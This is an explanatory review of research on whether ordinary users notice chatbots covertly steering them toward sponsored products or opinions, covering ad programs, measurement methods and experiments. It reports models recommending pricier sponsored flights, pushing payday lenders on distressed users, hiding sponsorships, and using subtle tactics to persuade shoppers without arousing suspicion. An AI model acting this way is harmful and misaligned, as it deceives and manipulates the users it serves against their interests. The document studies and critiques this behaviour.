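# How well ordinary users detect self-interested steering by conversational AI

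## What self-interested steering is and what noticing it involves

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice on everything from recipes to loans, and several of the largest chatbots now also earn money from advertising. Suppose a user asks one for a plan to track calories. The reply sets a daily target, suggests weighing food for the first two weeks, and recommends logging every meal in a particular app, which it describes as the easiest way to stay consistent. The plan is sound, but the app costs twelve dollars a month, a free one would do the same job, and the app's maker pays the chatbot's owner for each new subscriber. Nothing on the screen tells the user about the payment.

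Self-interested steering occurs when a chatbot appears to give neutral help but pushes users towards a choice or opinion because doing so benefits someone other than the user (the beneficiary). The example has two beneficiaries, the app's maker and the chatbot's owner, but a beneficiary need not sell anything. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay from the month OpenAI announced its advertising plans, raises the possibility that an answer on a political issue might favour whichever party had paid the company or, without any payment, the views of the model's corporate owners.

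The most important word in the definition is "because". If the chatbot had recommended the same app after mistaking it for a free one, the user would still lose twelve dollars a month, but the recommendation would be an honest error.

Unintended bias is harder to separate from self-interested steering. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a study in which five leading AI models overwhelmingly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The makers of those brands benefit, but the pattern followed name recognition and online visibility, which can shape a model's output without anyone paying for it. Favouritism towards the model's own maker is even harder to classify. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, lists a study in which models ranked AI products from their own companies about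 0.2 places higher than benchmark results justified. This counts as steering if the company wanted it, but outsiders usually can't tell that from the rankings.

Open persuasion also falls outside the definition, because the user knows it is happening. A labeled advertisement under the answer is one example. The Sponsored Agents in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* are another, at least at the outset. In this format, which has been under test since September 2026, a user who clicks an advertisement starts a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The calorie example is more like native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the editorial content around it.

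Developers sometimes have mixed motives. They make their chatbots cautious about medicines partly to protect patients and partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment on healthcare decisions, found that a chatbot almost always attached warnings when it discussed medication, yet recommended diagnostic tests without any caveat 94.5% of the time. Decisions shifted in the same direction, as spending on medicines fell and spending on tests rose modestly. This caution benefits the developer and may also benefit the patient, so it seems fair to call it steering only to the extent that their interests diverge.

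Flattery is borderline too. A chatbot that praises every meal the user logs may bring that user back more often, and an owner who sells subscriptions or advertising space profits from the visits. But the praise pushes no product or particular opinion, many users enjoy it, and it can emerge from training a model on what users like without anyone at the company intending to keep them coming back. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". If so, OpenAI has one less motive for flattery, but ChatGPT may still flatter users. A user may also correctly notice that a chatbot is flattering them but be unable to name anything it is pushing. The case is clearer when flattery supports a push, as when the chatbot compliments the user's high standards just before it recommends the more expensive app.

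### The steps from cue to resistance

A user's own vigilance protects them from a steered reply only if five things happen. The reply must contain a cue, and the user must notice it, recognize it as an attempt at persuasion, identify what the chatbot is pushing and for whom, and discount the advice accordingly. From here on, "detection" means noticing that steering took place and correctly saying what was being pushed. "Influence" means the change in the user's choice or opinion that the steering causes, whether or not the user noticed it.

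A steered reply can lack any cue that would give it away. In the calorie example the possible cues are slight. The reply mentions one app where it could have mentioned three, leaves out the price, and is a little too warm. The user has no unsteered version to compare it with, and the general quality of the answer doesn't reveal much either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of advertisements woven into chatbot replies, found that instructing models to serve advertisements lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. When a reply contains no cue, reading it more carefully won't help. The user can only be suspicious of everything, which leads to false alarms, meaning reports of steering where there was none.

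Even when the cue is there, the user may miss it, because someone who wants a daily calorie target reads for the number and skims the rest. Or the user may notice that the reply names only one app but take this for a tip like one from a friend. Recognizing it as steering takes persuasion knowledge, which is what a person knows about how, why and by whom they may be persuaded, and how to respond.

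A user can also be right to suspect steering but wrong about what is being promoted. Someone might conclude that the chatbot is trying to sell an upgrade to its own paid version, ignore the upgrade, and install the app it is actually promoting. Another user might notice that the chatbot is promoting the app but attribute this to a quirk of the chatbot rather than to payment. That user knows what the chatbot promoted but not for whom, and so has less reason to distrust its next recommendation.

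A user can get all of this right and still install the app. That can be reasonable, because a paid recommendation may be a good one and finding out takes time. It's also unclear how much to discount the recommendation, since a user who knows it was paid for still doesn't know what an honest one would have been. Arguments can persuade even people who know the other side is trying to win them over, as people in a debate do. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites a large randomised trial in which GPT-4 was roughly 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent.

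Conversely, a user who always checks prices on a second website may avoid the twelve-dollar app without suspecting any steering. So low detection in a study does not show that influence was high, and a warning that makes more people notice steering may not change their choices.

### Which chatbots carry advertising in late 2026

ChatGPT is the biggest case. OpenAI, its maker, confirmed plans for advertising in January 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reports that the pilot began on 9 February for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free tier and the low-cost Go tier. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the program covered 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, on a service that over 1.2 billion people use each week. Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no advertisements, and people on the Free tier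 can opt out in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

OpenAI set out its advertising rules in the January statement, before the launch. It promised what it calls answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also said it would label ads clearly and keep them separate from the answer, and it planned to start by placing them at the bottom. It ruled out showing ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. OpenAI repeated the promise about labels and independent answers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which announced in August that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion.

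The choice of advertisement, by contrast, depends closely on what the user writes. OpenAI's system picks one to fit the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, may also use the user's wider ChatGPT history. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets the user's intent over several turns of conversation and runs the auction among advertisers. This doesn't break the promise, but the advertisement under a calorie plan will probably be for something like a calorie app, so users must rely almost entirely on the label and the gap on the screen to tell the advertisement from the plan.

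Users can see the label on an advertisement, but they have to trust that advertising doesn't influence the answers. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of users dismissing advertisements in a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). One would expect similar results whether people found the advertisements harmless or barely noticed them.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares other companies' official documentation as of that spring and finds a cautious pattern of clearly labeled sponsored items. Microsoft shows advertisements in the search and answer functions of its assistant, Copilot. Google places them above and below its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. In some markets it also places them inside the summaries, closer to the answer than OpenAI's advertisements,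 which appear at the bottom of the page. Meta AI has a shopping mode and Perplexity shows product cards with a buying function; both are commercial features, though not quite advertisements in the usual sense. Anthropic has pledged to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on responses, and no unsolicited third-party product placements.

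These pledges concern only advertisers and third parties, while the definition of steering also covers a chatbot that favours its owner's products or opinions. The pledges also apply only to the companies' own chatbots. A travel site or shop that builds an assistant on one of the same models writes its own instructions for it. The formats are still changing, too. In the August announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would explore ways for businesses to reach consumers "in more native ways".

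### Whether models favour a sponsor over the user

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models from seven families behave when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website, with a mild request added to its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes and the user normally never sees. One version asked the model to try to guide customers towards flights from sponsoring airlines. A simulated customer then wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had two comparable flights to offer, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $699.

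Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models picked the sponsored flight more often for customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than for those who seemed poor (49%).

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the condition, and Grok 4.1 Fast almost always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any of the replies, so a user who checked those facts would have found nothing wrong. When models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, although they had not been instructed to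 hide it. Most of these replies therefore lacked the plainest cue that the user was being steered. The models concealed the price less often, in 21% of cases. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding a sponsorship may breach American rules on deceptive advertising.

The models that promoted the sponsored flight most were also not the ones that concealed the sponsorship most often. Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsored flight above the customer's own choice about 95% of the time, but concealed the sponsorship less than 40% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight more, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A user who judges a chatbot by how much it sounds like a salesperson would notice Grok's steering, but couldn't tell from Claude's tone who was paying.

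The starkest result concerns payday lenders, which offer short-term, high-cost loans and profit when borrowers fall into repeated debt. Wu and colleagues had a customer in serious financial trouble ask for advice, and told the models to promote these lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of replies, while every other model tested did so in more than 60%.

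Wu and colleagues worded the operator's instructions as suggestions so that the models could decline, and Claude's behaviour with the lenders shows that declining was possible. They were anticipating the objection that a model which follows its operator's instructions is only doing its job, as a shop assistant would. Asking for better behaviour worked on many models but not all. When the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight even more, at rates above 90%. The experiments are limited because the customers were simulated, price was almost the only difference between the flights, and the companies have since replaced most of these models.

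Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten openly downloadable models and two older OpenAI ones. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with a range from 17% to 81%, and hid the sponsorship in 72% of the cases where they mentioned that flight. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 100 trials. The repetition also showed that such measurements are easily distorted. Another AI model judges whether a reply discloses the sponsorship. When Maier and colleagues also gave this judge the tested model's private reasoning, which contains the sponsors' names, the measured concealment rate was only 3%. That low figure was an artefact, because the user never sees the reasoning.

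Their most useful finding for users is a precaution that doesn't require detecting the steering. When the simulated customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open models and from 53.0% to zero on the other two. This requires options to compare, and for the payday lenders Maier and colleagues see no remedy except safety training of the model itself.

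In all of these tests the operator asked for the favour. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether an advertisement alone can sway a model's choice, in a study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published on 11 November 2026. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that they gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, sometimes alone and sometimes immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. In four instances the share rose from zero to 100%.

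The average combines very different results for different companies. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French account of the study, the shift exceeded 20 percentage points for Google's three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect.

The steering in these answers would be very hard for a patient to detect, because the models gave reasonable recommendations on reasonable grounds. The advertisement mostly changed which medically acceptable treatment the models chose, and it did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly worse drugs. When the models explained their choices in free text, only 29.9% of the responses mentioned the advertisement. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the manufacturer's arguments from the advertisement, compared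 with 19.4% in other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change.

Omar and colleagues put the advertisement into the text that the model reads before it answers. OpenAI promises to prevent this mixing in ChatGPT and also keeps advertisements away from health topics, so the study does not show that advertising in ChatGPT works this way. The result is better read as an estimate of what happens if the separation fails, or if a company never sets one up. For consumer health, *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in working systems, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. Omar and colleagues did not examine whether the altered recommendations changed patients' or doctors' decisions.

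## How studies measure whether people noticed

Researchers can only infer whether the user in the calorie example noticed the paid recommendation, based on what the user writes or how they answer questions. Some count participants' unprompted comments. Others ask a yes/no question after the task, ask participants to name what the chatbot promoted, or have them rate the chatbot's balance or their own ability to spot steering. These measures can give very different figures for the same conversation.

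### Comments, questions and ratings

Unprompted comments are the strictest evidence that people noticed. The 179 participants in *Ads that Talk Back* believed they were assessing a chatbot's personality. Some saw a small "Sponsored" link under the replies, but the researchers did not mention advertising until after the conversations. Roughly 18 people raised it with the chatbot anyway. One had counted three mentions of the same brand and asked whether the chatbot was its "spokesbot". That person clearly noticed while there was still time to act on it. But a count of comments misses everyone who noticed and kept quiet, perhaps because they didn't mind or wanted to finish the task, so it should be treated as a minimum.

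A yes/no question gets an answer from every participant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people choose an e-book through a chatbot or a search page that favoured randomly selected sponsored titles, then asked whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. But "bias" is vague. A participant might answer yes because the chatbot kept suggesting bestsellers, or notice a sales pitch and answer no because they didn't think of it as bias.

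A yes also doesn't show that the person understood which way the chatbot was pushing. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. They counted "likely yes" and "definitely yes" as correct detection of a slanted chatbot, so a participant who mistook a conservative chatbot for a liberal one would have counted as correct.

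Questions about brands can overstate detection because people may notice a brand without recognizing it as advertising. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups of *Ads that Talk Back* noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy.

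Asking people to name the promoted item is more demanding. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants discussed two Haruki Murakami novels with a shopping assistant that favoured one of them. They then reported whether the assistant had tried to influence their choice and, if so, towards which book. Around 61% said it had, and 96.3% of those named the right book.

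With two books, however, a blind guess is right half the time. Werner and colleagues also report 78.4% correct guesses, but they counted half of the people who reported no steering as correct, reasoning that these people would have picked the right book half the time by chance. Only about 59% of participants both reported steering and named the right book. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) discusses how guessing can pass for detection in such forced-choice tasks, and describes designs that include catch trials, in which there is nothing to detect.

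A longer list of options makes lucky guesses rarer. Salvi and colleagues showed participants every book that had come up in their session, a fifth of them sponsored, and scored the accuracy of their answers, giving zero to anyone who had reported no bias. But participants who noticed nothing at the time can also answer correctly from memory. In the Murakami experiment, the assistant mentioned a book nearly twice as often when steering participants towards it. Once the researchers suggest that there was a favourite, a participant can think back to the book that came up most.

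Users can find it harder to identify an opinion a chatbot favors than a product it promotes. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants reported right after a political conversation whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most were right, but participants were less accurate when the chatbot had disagreed, possibly because its respectful tone hid the disagreement.

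People's ratings of their own ability to notice steering are the weakest evidence. *Ads that Talk Back* asked participants whether they could tell if a chatbot had been instructed to advertise to them. 35.2% thought they could, 34.6% thought they couldn't, and the rest said it depended. These answers measure confidence, and some came from people whose chatbot had shown no ads.

Participants also rated statements such as "The chatbot gave neutral (fair) responses". A blunt tone or an unwelcome answer can lower such ratings, and they may stay high when steering succeeds, because the persuaded user now agrees with the chatbot. Participants found the version built on GPT-4o more credible with advertisements than without, and some mistook the advertising links for references.

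### Suspicion and memory

Asking participants about bias alerts them to the possibility of it. In *Ads that Talk Back*, most people began to see the advertisements negatively only when they reached the questions about advertising. Question order matters for the same reason. Salvi and colleagues invited free comments only after asking about bias, so those comments can't count as unprompted.

To avoid deceiving participants, Werner and colleagues told them before the conversation that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. This gave participants a reason to be suspicious. They were also offered £2 for correct answers about the steering. Even someone who noticed nothing therefore had good reason to answer "yes", so 61% is probably higher than the share of unsuspecting shoppers who would notice.

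Memory adds errors in both directions. A user may briefly doubt a reply and forget it before the questionnaire, or may become suspicious only while filling it in. This difference matters because suspicion can protect users only if it arises before they make a decision. People also remember things that never happened. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 29.5% of participants in an unlabeled group recalled seeing an AI label. Researchers could interrupt the conversation to ask about suspicion, but that would warn users for the rest of it. A button for flagging odd replies would intrude less, but it would also hint that some replies might be odd.

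### Signal detection theory

Suppose a warning raises the share of users who report steering from 25% to 60%. The users may have become better at telling steered replies from neutral ones, or they may have become more suspicious of every reply. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish these two possibilities.

Replies vary in how much evidence of steering they give the user. A reply that names one app and omits the price gives more than a reply that compares three apps. But neutral replies sometimes name only one app too, so the evidence from steered and neutral replies forms two overlapping bell curves, with the steered curve further to the right. The user reports steering whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of steered replies that the user reports (the rest are misses), and the false-alarm rate F is the share of neutral replies that the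 user reports.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that the curves are equally wide:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

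The formulas follow from placing the neutral peak at 0, the steered peak at d′ and the threshold at k. The share of neutral replies beyond the threshold then gives z(F) = −k, and the share of steered replies beyond it gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes k and leaves d′. The midpoint between the peaks is d′/2, so c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A d′ of 0 means that the user can't tell steered replies from neutral ones. A positive c means that the user is reluctant to report steering, and a negative c means that the user is quick to report it. A stricter threshold lowers both hits and false alarms, which is why *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) cautions against taking "I didn't see it" at face value. The person may have had little evidence, or may have needed a lot of it before reporting steering.

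The following numbers are invented. Unwarned users report 25% of steered replies and 8% of neutral ones, while warned users report 60% and 40%.

| Invented example | Unwarned users | Warned users |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (H) | 25% | 60% |
| False alarms (F) | 8% | 40% |
| z(H) | −0.674 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −1.405 | −0.253 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.04 | 0 |

The warning more than doubles the hits, but false alarms rise fivefold and sensitivity falls. Counting only hits would make the warning look like a success. If the unwarned users had merely lowered their threshold to the midpoint, they would have reached 64% hits with 36% false alarms, which is more hits and fewer false alarms than the warned users had.

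In the invented example, the gap between hits and false alarms grows from 17 points to 20 even though d′ falls. This can happen because the gap depends on the threshold as well as on sensitivity, and it is bound to be small when people rarely report anything. But d′ relies on the assumption of equal bell curves, so the result is worth checking another way. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which concerns recommender systems, uses a nonparametric measure called A′, for which 0.5 is chance. In the example, A′ also falls, from about 0.72 to 0.67.

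*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used d′ to measure how well people told AI teammates from human ones. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, the researchers corrected such rates by adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of teammates judged. They also excluded "not sure" answers. Studies of steering would have to decide how to treat those answers too, since many users would probably give them.

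Participants in steering experiments often have only one conversation each, so d′ is calculated for the group rather than for each person. When people have different thresholds for reporting steering, the group's d′ understates how well a typical person can detect it. If some people heed a warning and others ignore it, the group's d′ can even fall although nobody has become worse at telling steered replies from unsteered ones. Giving each person several conversations would solve this, but participants would know what to look for after the first round of questions.

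### Base rates

How much users should trust their suspicion also depends on the base rate, the share of replies that are steered. Suppose the base rate is 5%, which is also an invented number. Of 2,000 replies, 100 would then be steered and 1,900 neutral. The unwarned users in the example would report 25 of the steered replies and 152 of the neutral ones, so about 14% of their reports would be correct. The warned users would report 60 steered replies and 760 neutral ones, so about 7% of their reports would be correct.

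In an experiment that steered half of its conversations, the same users' reports would be right much more often, 76% of the time without the warning and 60% with it.

A suspicion can be worth acting on even if it is usually wrong. The warned users wrongly suspect about 13 honest replies for each steered reply they catch. If they respond to each suspicion with a quick price check on another site, the effort may be worthwhile for a payday loan but not for a jar of spices. If they instead ignore the advice in every reply they suspect, they lose 760 honest answers.

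### What a claim of better detection requires

To show that people detect steering, a study needs a comparison group that does the same task with a neutral chatbot and answers the same questions. Without one, it can't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often people report steering when there was none. Werner and colleagues steered one group towards each novel and had no neutral group. The difference between their groups shows how many choices the steering changed, but because everyone was steered, "yes" was the correct answer for every participant asked whether the chatbot had steered them.

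In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54% of people with a slanted chatbot called it biased. The study also had a neutral chatbot, but the analysis kept everyone in that group whatever they had answered, and the paper doesn't report what share of them called their chatbot biased (the false-alarm rate). If that rate were 10%, d′ would be about 1.4, but if it were 50%, d′ would be 0.1, barely better than guessing.

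A false-alarm rate is valid only if the neutral chatbot is actually neutral. In one study, the neutral chatbot unexpectedly moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on some topics, so participants who called it biased may have been right. In the e-book experiment, 22.3% of participants reported bias when the chatbot actively promoted sponsored books, and 10.7% did when it only placed them first. Treating 10.7% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.48, but that chatbot wasn't neutral either, since it still favored sponsored books.

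To show that a warning or label improves detection, researchers need to test both chatbots that steer users and neutral ones, each with and without the intervention. They can then compare how often people wrongly suspect a neutral chatbot as well as how often they notice real steering. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had participants rate how manipulative the conversation was, but every participant talked to a persuading chatbot. Higher ratings after a disclosure therefore can't show whether it would have made people suspicious of a neutral chatbot too.

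Studies need to measure influence separately from noticing, for example by recording which product people choose or how far their opinion moves. Comparing people who noticed the steering with people who didn't is not enough to show that noticing reduced the influence, because people were not randomly assigned to notice. Those who noticed may have held firmer views to begin with, or may have met a pushier chatbot. Fisher and colleagues give this caution about their own comparison. A sounder test is whether a warning brings the choices of the whole steered group, including people who noticed nothing, closer to those of the neutral group.

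## Whether shoppers notice a chatbot promoting products

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that promoted particular books more than doubled the share of shoppers who chose them. Fewer than one in four of its users reported noticing any bias. The experiment is especially useful because it recorded both what people chose and what they noticed, and compared several ways of promoting the same products.

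The 2,012 participants lived in the United States and read e-books at least one or two days a week. They expected to receive the book they picked from a catalog of 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. When someone told the chatbot what they wanted to read, it retrieved the five closest matches, and the software randomly marked one as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and shoppers who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The share of sponsored choices did not differ significantly between the models.

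Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top of the results. Another was a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its original catalog description. A third, the persuading chatbot, wrote its own descriptions, under instructions to nudge people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to admit it. The labeled chatbot had the same goal, but participants learned beforehand that it would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. The concealed chatbot had to persuade people without arousing their suspicion.

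| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Accuracy among those who reported bias | Detection accuracy, all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with catalog descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, labeled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
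| Persuading chatbot, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect. The search page's 22.4% was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the chatbot with catalog descriptions did not differ significantly from the search page. So a chat window doesn't by itself make shoppers much easier to steer. The effect was large only when the chatbot was instructed to persuade.

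The two lowest detection scores, 2.9% and 3.6%, are weak evidence that shoppers fail to notice promotion. In those versions, the promotion consisted only of the order of the books and changed few choices, so there was little to notice.

### Few noticed, but most of those who did were right

The 17.9% detection accuracy is an average score, not the share of people who noticed the chatbot's promotion. Participants who reported no bias scored zero. Those who reported bias ticked the books that the chatbot had seemed to favor, and their score was the share of ticked books that were actually sponsored. For example, someone who ticked one sponsored book and one unsponsored book scored 50%, while someone who ticked only one sponsored book scored 100%, even if the chatbot had promoted three others.

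The score for the persuading chatbot is thus roughly the share of its users who reported bias (22.3%) multiplied by the average share of the books they ticked that were sponsored (80.1%). Most users did not report bias, but those who did could usually identify the books the chatbot was promoting. The few who reported bias in the search page did little better than guess which books were sponsored.

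The 80.1% comes from only 90 people, who were probably more attentive than the rest. The survey did not ask the others to name a book, so we don't know whether they could have. The 61% who reported steering in the Murakami experiment had more reason to be suspicious from the start.

The persuading chatbot must have swayed some shoppers who reported no bias. It raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over the chatbot with catalog descriptions. Even if it swayed everyone who reported bias, they would account for only 22.3 of those points. So at least 12 in every 100 shoppers chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion and reported no bias. The real number is probably higher, since some of those who noticed the bias presumably resisted it.

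Users found the steering even harder to notice when the chatbot concealed it. They reported bias only slightly more often than users of the chatbot with catalog descriptions, which wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and the difference could be due to chance. Yet they chose sponsored books 13.8 points more often. Concealed steering had about 20 points less influence than open enthusiasm.

The steering also did not leave shoppers feeling badly served. They rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the persuading chatbot and the chatbot that used catalog descriptions, and at 3.85 with the search page. A shopper relying on a vague sense that something was off would therefore have had no reason to suspect the steering.

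### How the replies steered

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' sales tactics into eleven types, six that make a book more attractive and five that make it less attractive. They had three AI models label the book descriptions in 1,207 conversations and counted a tactic only when all three agreed.

The persuading chatbot's most common tactic was praise. It used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. It was also more likely to connect sponsored books with the shopper's own tastes (by 65 points), to make flattering claims about their reception that the catalog could neither confirm nor refute (43 points), and to cite their popularity (33 points). Claims that contradicted the catalog were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

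The chatbot attached caveats or warnings to rival books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books. The researchers' examples include "Well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow". It also gave rivals flat, minimal descriptions, such as "A collection of cosmic horror short stories", 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of rivals.

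The two best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about rival books and flat descriptions of them. Conversations in which the chatbot gave caveats only about rivals were 20.9 percentage points more likely to end with the shopper choosing a sponsored book than those in which it treated all the books alike. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 points for appeals to the shopper's tastes. Praise showed no clear association, probably because it appeared in almost every conversation, leaving few without it for comparison.

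These are correlations, because the models picked their tactics during the conversations. A hesitant shopper might have asked more questions, drawn out more caveats about the rival books, and also been easier to sway. To test whether the tactics themselves sway shoppers, researchers would have to assign them at random, for instance by having one chatbot only praise and another only find fault.

Still, shoppers could easily miss faint praise for the alternatives. A caveat about a slow plot makes the chatbot seem balanced, and if it is also true, checking it won't expose the steering. A flat description is even harder to object to because it contains nothing suspicious. To notice the steering, the shopper has to compare all five descriptions and wonder why one book got a paragraph and another a single line. Even then, the first book may have got more space because it seemed the best fit for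 the shopper. In the calorie example, the reply might mention the free app after all, but call it "a basic tracker" and add that some users find its food database patchy.

Even the researchers had some trouble identifying flat descriptions. Two of them independently coded a sample of 75 book descriptions using written definitions, and they agreed less about this tactic than about any other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Shoppers would probably find the tactic harder to spot, since they have no definitions and aren't looking for it.

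In the concealed version, the models mostly removed the differences that a shopper could see at a glance. Their instructions asked for descriptions of similar length, and the gap in length shrank from 67 words to 29. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. Caveats about rivals fell less, from 55 points to 38. Together, the changes in tactics and wording statistically account for more than 90% of the influence that the concealed version lost. The features that made the persuasion work therefore seem to overlap with those that made it noticeable. But the concealed version still changed about one choice in seven.

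### The version with labels

In the labeled version, participants saw a sponsorship label and an intent disclosure, which is a notice of what the AI has been instructed to make the user think or do. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% for participants who saw neither.

Salvi and colleagues had predicted a clear reduction, but the 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the measures may still have had a moderately useful effect. The result does rule out that labels and a notice brought choices of promoted products close to 26.8%, the rate with the chatbot that wasn't persuading.

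One reason may be that the labeled chatbot used nearly the same mix of sales tactics as the unlabeled one. Occasionally it even presented sponsorship as a sign that the book was good or particularly relevant.

The detection result is harder to interpret. Even with an explicit notice and visible labels, 60% of participants said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot argued. The vagueness of the word "bias" may also explain the result, since a shopper who had been told about the promotion could answer "no" while knowing exactly which books were sponsored. Asking everyone which books had carried a label would have separated the two explanations. The 35.1% figure probably understates how many people knew what the chatbot was promoting.

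The timing also weakens the comparison. The unlabeled persuading chatbot ran from 19 to 26 January 2026, and the labeled and concealed versions ran from 9 to 11 February. OpenAI started its advertising pilot in ChatGPT on 9 February, and the news could have made some participants more alert to promotion. It can't have made everyone much more suspicious, since few users of the concealed version reported bias on those days. The rise in reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9% is probably too large for timing to explain. The 5.7-point difference in choices is small enough that a change in the mix of participants could have created it or hidden a larger one.

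### What shoppers did once they knew

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or trade it for a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each version, and the differences were not significant. The researchers then explained the experiment, showed participants which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuading versions, by 3.2 points with the chatbot that used catalog descriptions, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. Among users of the unlabeled persuading chatbot, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had first kept their book switched to the dollar, and five people switched from the dollar to the book.

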